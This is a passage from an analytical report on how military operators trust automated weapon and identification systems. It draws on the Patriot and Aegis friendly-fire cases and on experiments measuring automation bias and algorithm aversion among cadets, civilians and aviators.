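Hawley's 2007 review of the Army's efforts to fit Patriot to its operators, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. *Patriot Wars* describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which must be an error, since the crew engaged the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley's 2011 article in the Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, also gives 11 as the total for all types of target.

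The official figures agree. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, of which eight were clear successes and one a probable success, and two firings at coalition aircraft. (In a third friendly-fire incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.)

The board also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Two mistaken firings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Real targets were so rare that even this low error rate made 18% of the firings wrong. The same arithmetic made most of the hypothetical aid's warnings false in an earlier section. A crew could watch thousands of friendly flights pass safely and reasonably conclude that the system rarely made mistakes, yet know very little about how far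 to trust it when it reported an attack. Two accidents are too few to give a dependable rate for any future war.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Research supported the Army's early guidance against using automatic mode. Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight, but the studies suggested it was unsuitable against aircraft. Its algorithms were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

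Hawley writes that the Army came home from the 1991 Gulf War "very full of itself" about Patriot, because automatic mode had appeared to work against Iraq's Scuds. This self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. Classification errors in automatic mode had also reportedly almost led crews to fire on friendly aircraft, but these accounts were only anecdotal and no such shootdown occurred.

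Patriot's success against Scuds in the Gulf War was itself disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, reviewed two official Army studies and a rival analysis that two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made from television news footage. It found an "absolute contradiction" between the rival analysis and the Army's scores. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that the computer could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft in a crowded sky, which is a different task from intercepting missiles. The Army's trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because it extended from intercepting missiles to identifying aircraft.

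According to Hawley, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or procedures. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that warned against the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. A technical specialist from the inquiry into the shootdowns later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley therefore has a stake in the argument, although the paper's date supports Hawley's claim to have seen the danger early.

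Training reinforced crews' trust in Patriot. After 1991, the Army gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. The Army's inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement, and described a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". The RAF board described the firing doctrine in almost the same words. It considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but said their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The British and American investigators shared information, so their findings are not entirely independent.

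Drills probably teach crews to trust the system, even if no instructor mentions trust. When the script calls for a missile attack and the computer reports one, the report is correct, and the crew that accepts it fastest gets the best result. Each repetition feels like more evidence that the system is reliable, but the exercise includes no cases in which the system could be wrong.

Crews also lost practice at the work that might have given them reasons for doubt. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

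### Where a crew can influence the logic

Hawley found that automatic mode lacked "decision leverage points", and the 2003 shootdowns show how such controls might have helped. One might have let a crew narrow the definition of an anti-radiation missile to the types Iraq possessed. Another might have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles but required the crew's consent whenever a track could be an aircraft. Patriot units did enter identification criteria before a battle, but these didn't help the crew once the Tornado's symbol was on the screen and they had a minute left.

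Putting the launchers on standby was an attempt to control engagements with a setting meant for another purpose. The Army later replaced this workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Armed Forces Journal describes the feature as a step back from fully automated engagement. It also separates consent to fire from preparing the launcher, so readying a launcher no longer implies consent.

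Aegis divides its automation more finely than Patriot does. Its crews can switch on several sets of automatic rules, called doctrines, separately or together. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares these doctrines with Patriot's modes roughly as follows.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Asking aircraft to identify themselves | One doctrine sends queries automatically within a set area | Automatic identification mode uses the replies |
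| Labelling tracks | A separate doctrine assigns friend, unknown or hostile | The same mode assigns the label |
| Clearing false tracks | Another doctrine removes tracks that meet set criteria, such as weather clutter | No separate setting in the comparison |
| Picking out threats for the crew to engage | "Auto SM" doctrine | Semi-automatic mode |
| Firing unless the crew intervene | "Auto-Special" doctrine, for threats that meet set parameters | Automatic mode, for threats that meet set parameters |

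Kahn and colleagues consider Patriot and Aegis very similar in function and see the main difference in the organisations that use them. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could identify it automatically, and warned in a 1991 training manual that the identification equipment might be faulty. Navy training made the people at the consoles responsible.

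Hawley emphasises the design of the controls more than Kahn and colleagues do, but their explanations are compatible. Finer settings give a crew more influence only if the crew knows which settings are active and has learned when to change them. Crews have little reason to learn this if their organisation expects them to trust the default.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the deadliest of these accidents. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The flight was late and headed towards the ship. It did not answer repeated radio warnings, some of which addressed it as an Iranian fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles,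 killing some 290 people.

Aegis had recorded the airliner's movements and the operators' actions at their consoles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty of the Navy, compared these recordings with what the crew remembered and found two important differences.

Flight 655's transponder sent a Mode III code, the kind civilian aircraft use, throughout its flight. But the sailor responsible for identification saw a military Mode II code on a separate indicator and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The sailor had selected the airliner's symbol on the screen, but the indicator did not follow the symbol as it moved. For almost 90 seconds it kept receiving signals from near the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions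 that day carried signals unusually far.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another check that failed. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published timetable, but the sailor found no match. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Dubai was in a different time zone from Bandar Abbas.

The other disagreement concerned altitude. Aegis recorded a steady climb, but in the last minute a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack. Several others remembered a descent too. The table compares the recorded altitudes with those crew members recalled.

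| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The investigators never fully explained the false reports. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit the event they expect. The sailor may also have confused range with altitude. One supervisor remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which matched the height of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after impact, so some of the low figures may have come from after the missiles struck.

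### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Navy's investigation supports only part of the account by Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. Aegis measured the climb accurately and recorded the right transponder code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew then changed the label to F-14. The civilian code suggested an airliner, but any aircraft can send one, including a disguised attacker.

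The crew therefore did not overrule a correct identification by the machine. There is little sign that the officers thought Aegis unreliable, although Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of bias against automation. The officers relied on what other people told them about the system's data. The captain normally left the consoles to operators who had more training in reading them. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have seen the true altitude on their console, but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. This officer later told investigators that the data had meant little in the moment, and that they had responded to colleagues they knew to be reliable.

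The first mistake resembles automation bias, because the crew accepted an instrument reading without asking where the signal came from. In the last minute, they neglected a better instrument. They relied too much on one part of the system and too little on another, and a single measure of their trust in Aegis would not have shown this.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had had only the system's own data. Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the altitude report was likely to have decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching a ship in combat and not answering its warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal.

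The captain of a nearby warship, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at about 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat, partly because of its course relative to the Sides and its lack of radar emissions. The available evidence clearly allowed a better judgement. But the Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides.

### USS Gettysburg

A more recent Aegis case shows the danger of trusting an instrument that the crew does not know has failed. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for more missiles. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

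According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft and the data link that shares aircraft positions had both been failing on and off for some time. The sailors on duty did not know that the recognition equipment was not working, so they would have had no reason to discount the absence of a friendly signal, even though it was meaningless. A naval officer said the fault came from a software problem that also affected other ships.

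The equipment was only one of the causes. The cruiser had spent just seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strike. Its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

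Friendly fire also brought down US F-15Es in Kuwait in March 2026. The incident would belong with these cases of misplaced trust in automation only if investigators established that an automated system had misled the people who fired or had fired by itself. Friendly fire can also happen because a person misidentifies an aircraft or because units fail to tell one another where their aircraft are.

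### Which explanation fits best?

Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to study the 2003 shootdowns, was worried by what he saw as the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". These faults explain the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one, but even there it is hard to separate the crew's trust from their circumstances. A crew who thought the anti-radiation missile label had only an even chance of being right might still have fired, because a real missile would have been about to hit them.

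Hawley agrees that the crews showed automation bias, but traces it to decisions designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Vane had asked how the Army got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable, which was likely to lead to an answer about the organisation. But the RAF board, which was investigating a single accident, also listed doctrine, training and rules of engagement among the causes.

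Software was at fault in both Patriot shootdowns, since each began when the system falsely identified a missile, but "brittle" algorithms are not a complete explanation. For the Tornado, the computer applied criteria that people had made too broad, and a working transponder would have prevented the error. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Faulty software also does not explain the downing of Flight 655, which Aegis tracked accurately.

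Poor interfaces contributed most clearly to the shootdowns of the F/A-18 and Flight 655. With the F/A-18, an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire. With Flight 655, the indicator did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Crowe recommended changing the displays so that a commander could find crucial information quickly.

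The organisational explanation accounts for more of what went wrong with Patriot than any other. It explains why crews were not told about known faults, had so little practice at questioning the system's labels, and used classification criteria that nobody had adapted to Iraq. Other causes also mattered, because even a better-trained crew would have had only one minute to decide and no signal from the aircraft's transponder. On the Vincennes, the organisation encouraged human judgement, but the officers based their judgements on spoken reports that nobody checked.

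The response to the 2003 accidents risked the opposite error. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to request permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot had probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles it had engaged, and the rule did no harm only because no more came.

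## Do military personnel trust AI advice too much or too little?

Nobody measured how much the Patriot and Aegis crews trusted their systems before they fired. Researchers have since tested cadets, aviators, officers and civilians under controlled conditions, and some results suggest too much trust while others suggest too little. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than young civilians did. Israeli personnel were reluctant to accept an AI system's targeting recommendations, while civilians in a simulated drone war usually deferred to a robot whose advice was random. These studies measured different things, and some of their percentages are easy to misread.

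### How researchers measure trust

Some researchers ask people how much they trust AI, either in general or after using a particular system. Others record what people do, for example by timing how long they leave an automatic function on. Raees and Papangelis call the stated attitude "perceived" trust and the behaviour "demonstrated" trust, which is close to reliance.

In most experiments on advice, a person answers alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure. With only two possible answers, such as friend and enemy, every trial falls into one of four groups.

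| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | They agree | Changing the answer is over-reliance |
| First answer is wrong | Keeping the answer is under-reliance | They agree, and both are wrong |

When the aid agrees with a person's first answer and the person keeps it, researchers can't tell whether the person trusts the aid. They should therefore measure how often people rely too much using only trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, and how often people rely too little using only trials in which right advice contradicted a wrong one. Even then, a mistake doesn't prove that someone's trust was misplaced, because a person who is unsure of their own answer may have good reason to follow an aid that happens to be wrong.

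### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of military and civilian behaviour. The study tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. The cadets volunteered in May 2025 from a compulsory international relations course. The study compared them with 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

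Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, and then had limited time to identify ten more. The pictures partly hid the features of the first five and completely hid one feature of each of the last five.

After most answers, participants received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time regardless of the description.

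The study measured automation bias using AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer against a guide. It reported two pairs of percentages, which differ by a factor of two.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if half the trials had wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
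| Adjusted estimate from the paper's statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The denominator for the lower pair seems to be all easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The trial counts support this reading. With five easy trials each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice per trial, 236 cadets should produce about 524 such trials and 702 members of the public about 1,560, both close to the paper's totals.

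The adjusted estimates are more informative because they come from a model that uses only trials with wrong advice, so they describe how often people erred when the aid did. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Even the adjusted estimates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. They include trials in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, so there was no right answer to abandon. The public made more mistakes in practice and probably had more of these trials. If so, the real difference between the groups is larger than estimated.

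### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report high rates of algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice. The rates were 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to take good advice.

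The counts behind these rates do not support that conclusion. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of the 516 easy trials with AI advice. Only about half of those trials, or 258, would have contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to "reject" it in 229 of 258 trials, or 89%. The same calculation gives 90% for the public.

A participant can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. For all 229 cases to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in at least 89% of the trials with correct advice. Someone guessing between two options is wrong half the time, and the cadets had been wrong on 23% of the practice aircraft. At that rate, the AI would have correctly contradicted them about 59 times, which is too few to produce 229 rejections.

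The most likely explanation is that the count includes every trial in which the advice was right and the cadet kept their first answer. In most of these trials, the cadet would have identified the aircraft correctly and the AI would have agreed, leaving no reason to change the answer. The paper's appendix does not separate the trials by first answer, so the true rejection rate cannot be calculated from the published figures, and the cadets may have either resisted good advice or accepted it readily.

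Kahn and colleagues also urge caution about their measure because a person who keeps a wrong answer may distrust the algorithm or may just be confident in their own judgement.

### Why did the cadets give way less?

Skill may explain part of the difference. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Under the reliance rule, someone who is guessing should follow any aid they believe to be better than chance, while the cadets had more reason to resist the aid. Some of what the paper counts as automation bias among the public may therefore have been a sensible response to a task they could not do.

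The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, along with age, sex, background in AI and beliefs about AI. The gap between the groups remained, and none of these other factors had a detectable effect. But scores on five practice aircraft measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment for skill may be incomplete.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. On an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. However, in the statistical model, people with a stronger AI background were not detectably better at resisting wrong advice. The study also had no untrained cadets for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training or the kind of person who enters West Point made the difference.

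The groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Many people gained experience of AI tools in those years, which could have made them more impressed by AI or more alert to its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for people's first answers but, given this experience, less convincing for their response to AI advice. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 57% female, while the cadets came from one American institution and were 28% female.

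Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in training. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to them. The young civilians changed their answers about equally often under all the descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the adviser's description, but that description did not match its performance, because both versions were right about half the time. The experiment therefore tested whether people use information about an aid, but could not test whether their trust comes to match the aid's actual record.

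### Does knowing about AI help?

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), in which about 9,000 adults did the same aircraft task. They came from the United States, Australia, four European countries including Russia, and three East Asian countries.

The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

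The curve alone cannot establish this, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people followed less wrong advice, or that they rejected more correct advice. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the index and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

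Another of their results is better evidence that knowledge helps, because it seems to have helped less skilled people choose which advice to take. Among people who had done poorly in practice and later changed an answer after AI advice, those with little AI background made the right change only about half the time. The proportion rose to nearly 70% as background increased.

The study also supports the idea that people compare an aid's ability with their own. Participants who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The description of the adviser mattered too. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people more often than a well-tested algorithm, but the algorithm was more persuasive when both were described as still in training. Perhaps people expect an unfinished machine to do better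 than an inexperienced person.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable participants because there was no reason to think they would identify aircraft differently from the military personnel who do such work. The later West Point results weaken that argument, since cadets were better at the task and less easily misled.

### An adviser that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people deferred to the AI even more often. The participants were 135 people from a university sample and 423 people online, none of them trained military operators.

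Each participant saw eight aerial images, for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking every location as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it disagreed with the participant at random in half the trials.

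When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, but the difference was too small to prevent the drop in accuracy.

The aircraft studies counted changes across all trials with advice, so their figures look much lower. Roughly doubling those figures makes the results easier to compare. When a choice has two options and the advice is randomly right or wrong, the advice contradicts the person about half the time, however skilled they are. If people rarely change an answer after agreement, the rate of change after disagreement is about twice the overall rate.

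| Participants | Adviser | Changes across all advice | Changes after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | AI or human analyst | 14% | About 28% |
| Adults in nine countries | AI or human analyst | 23% | About 46% |
| University sample | Robot | Not comparable | 58% |
| Online sample | Robot | Not comparable | 67% |

The figures for the aircraft task include the harder trials. (In the text of their paper, Kahn and colleagues also give overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the young civilians, about half the rates in their tables, and do not explain the difference.)

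Much of the remaining gap probably arose because participants in the easier aircraft trials could compare the picture with a guide, while those in the drone task had to remember a symbol that was no longer visible. In the first drone experiment, people who reversed their answers had been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who resisted. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves.

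Participants were wrong about the robot, but they saw no evidence of this because they never learned which of their answers were correct. A fallible machine can also still be better than a person who remembers the image poorly. Trusting a random adviser is overtrust, but the result mostly shows how far people will trust a machine when they have no evidence about its performance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their identifications after 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, and after 67.9% with a talking humanoid.

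Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military identification, and they recommend repeating the work with trained personnel. An analyst who can reopen the image or ask for data from another sensor should be harder to sway than a participant who saw a symbol for less than a second.

### When a mistake would kill civilians

By contrast, the largest experimental study of serving personnel suggests that they trust AI advice too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the system explained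 its recommendations.

These participants were much closer to the intended users than the civilians in the drone experiments, and the replica resembled software that people use. The survey asked them to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and neither answer was obviously more cautious, whereas refusing a proposed strike is usually safer for civilians.

People may therefore reject an AI's recommendation because they don't want to kill, and might reject the same recommendation from a human. Holbrook and colleagues found a similar reluctance among civilian participants, who were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". To separate reluctance to kill from distrust of algorithms, an experiment has to present the same strike with human advice as well. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the Israeli experiments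 made this comparison and found that participants preferred human analysts, but less so when they saw more of the AI's source data.

Preferring human advice could still be reasonable if the analyst might have information about the target that the software lacks. The Israeli result is good evidence that personnel do not automatically accept AI targets, but it does not by itself show that they accept too few.

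Working with an AI adviser for a long time may change people's attitudes. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose between five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. In the options where fewer soldiers died, more civilians died but fewer people died overall.

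After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. No control group answered the questions repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes could have come from reconsidering the question rather than from the advice. The questions also had no correct answer, so the experiment can show that a robot influenced cadets but not that they trusted it too much.

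### What people say and what they do

Many cadets with a robot adviser said they doubted its moral judgement. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot group as a whole moved as far towards the adviser's recommendation as the group with a human adviser. The cadets who expressed distrust may have been the ones who kept their answers, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. Others may have accepted the robot's argument about the number of deaths without trusting the robot.

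In the West Point study, cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI and the public scored 0.59, although cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The index combines responses to seven statements, including that AI is exciting, that organisations use it unethically and that it has many beneficial applications. Someone could agree with all three without having a view on whether a particular program can identify an aircraft.

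One statement in the index, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, was more relevant. The public were more likely to agree than disagree with it, by 26.6 percentage points, while cadets were more likely to disagree, by 6.9 points. The index averaged this belief with excitement and worries about ethics, which hid a difference that might help explain the cadets' behaviour.

Surveys of officers often measure their opinions of AI systems rather than their trust while operating one. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has used conjoint experiments, in which each person judges hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Comparing the answers shows how much each feature matters. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko describes varying nine features of AI-enabled weapons, including how the military would use them and who would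 oversee them.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI-enabled machines in a hypothetical war with a comparably strong enemy. Their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, how effective they seemed and how they would be regulated. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that would help senior leaders with strategy. Their trust also depended on the AI's technical features, intended use and oversight.

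These officers' opinions matter because they may one day decide whether to buy or deploy an AI system, perhaps without giving the operators who have to use it a say. But Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they distrust. An officer might approve a system because an enemy has one, or because the law permits it, while doubting that it will work well.

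Public opinion polls are even less informative about trust. Gallup found Americans divided over developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, but some opponents may object because they expect the weapons to work.

### Aviators and automation

Few experiments have measured both what trained military personnel say about automation and how much they use it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measured both in 17 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators averaged 39 years of age and about 2,200 flight hours.

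The aviators handled four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the computer also suggested it when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

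Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about the automation they had just used. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust gave higher ratings on the checklist. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted the computer's suggestions.

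The task and the workload better predicted whether aviators used automation. Of the 68 trials, aviators turned to automation without prompting in 59 for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. Managing resources and tracking need continuous attention, so handing them over frees the most time. Aviators were also more likely to accept the computer's suggestions when they felt busier. Using automation more improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

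Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are a poor guide to whether aviators will use automation. Their results support that for this task, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship between questionnaire scores and use. If each of the 17 aviators contributes one trust score and one usage score, the correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be reliably distinguished from zero. The correlation of 0.31 between trust and use in the Tsukuba pasteurisation experiment would have been too weak to detect in such an analysis.

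The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. They may not have noticed the difference in five minutes, or they may have considered both versions good enough, as Ranes and colleagues suggest. The second explanation makes sense under the reliance rule. An aviator handling four tasks at once does each less well by hand, so even the 70% reliable automation might have been worth using. In that case, a change in trust would not have changed how much they used it.

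### Taking advice and supervising a system

The aviators' experiment is the closest of these studies to supervision, because participants decided when a machine should take over a task they remained responsible for. The others mainly test how people respond to one recommendation at a time, which is more relevant to an analyst who accepts or rejects a proposed target than to a Patriot crew monitoring a system in automatic mode.

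Participants in these experiments commit to an answer before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues mention deliberation before advice as a possible way to reduce overtrust. On a real display, the computer's label usually arrives with the track, so an operator may never form a separate opinion. The experiments could therefore understate how easily wrong labels mislead operators. They could also exaggerate resistance to good advice, because people may defend an answer they have already given.

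None of the aircraft trials tested the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a threat that the aid fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment could detect only mistakes from following wrong advice, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

The survey also took the median cadet only 12 minutes, and its advice was wrong about half the time. A working aid might be wrong only once in a long watch. Cadets who resisted wrong advice in the survey might become complacent and accept it after a night of correct labels.

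Experience could change the results in either direction. Cadets have military training but have not spent years using an aid that usually works. Operators who have may know its weaknesses better, or may have stopped looking for them. The aviators were experienced, but their trials were short and their mistakes had no consequences. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers later in their careers and members of other services.

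They also note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Someone following such a procedure would make the same error as someone with automation bias, but the organisation would be the cause. Cadets in the survey had no doctrine to follow and no commander to answer to, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had both.

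## Can operators still choose whether to rely when they oversee many targets or vehicles?

Trust can determine reliance only if the operator has a real alternative, such as checking the aid's output or doing the work by hand. The cadets in the aircraft survey could compare each picture with a guide. Someone who oversees eight drones, or a long list of proposed targets, may not have time for such checks or for manual work, and so might rely on a system they distrust.

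### One operator and several drones

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can run the "fan-out". A simple formula estimates it from neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to check a vehicle and give it new instructions.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other vehicles the operator can attend to while one works alone, and adding 1 counts that vehicle too. With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the operator can attend to three others before returning to the first, so the fan-out is four.

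Trust affects fan-out because the operator decides when to return to each drone. An operator who distrusts the same drones and returns to each after 30 seconds has a fan-out of 30/20 + 1, or 2.5. They can manage two drones comfortably, or three if they accept returning to some of them late. One or two of the drones now need another operator, even though they are as capable as before.

Four is also an optimistic figure, because an operator with four such drones is busy every second. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The results suggested that performance starts to suffer when people are busy more than about 70% of the time. Each drone in the example takes up a quarter of the operator's time, so even three would keep the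 operator busy 75% of the time, slightly above that limit.

Operators rarely decide how many vehicles they supervise. If a commander assigns more vehicles than the fan-out allows, the operator must either leave each vehicle alone for longer or spend less time on each visit. The table shows both options for the same drones.

| Drones assigned | Time each is alone if visits last 20 seconds | Longest visit that allows a return within 60 seconds |
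|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 6 | 100 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 8 | 140 seconds | 9 seconds |

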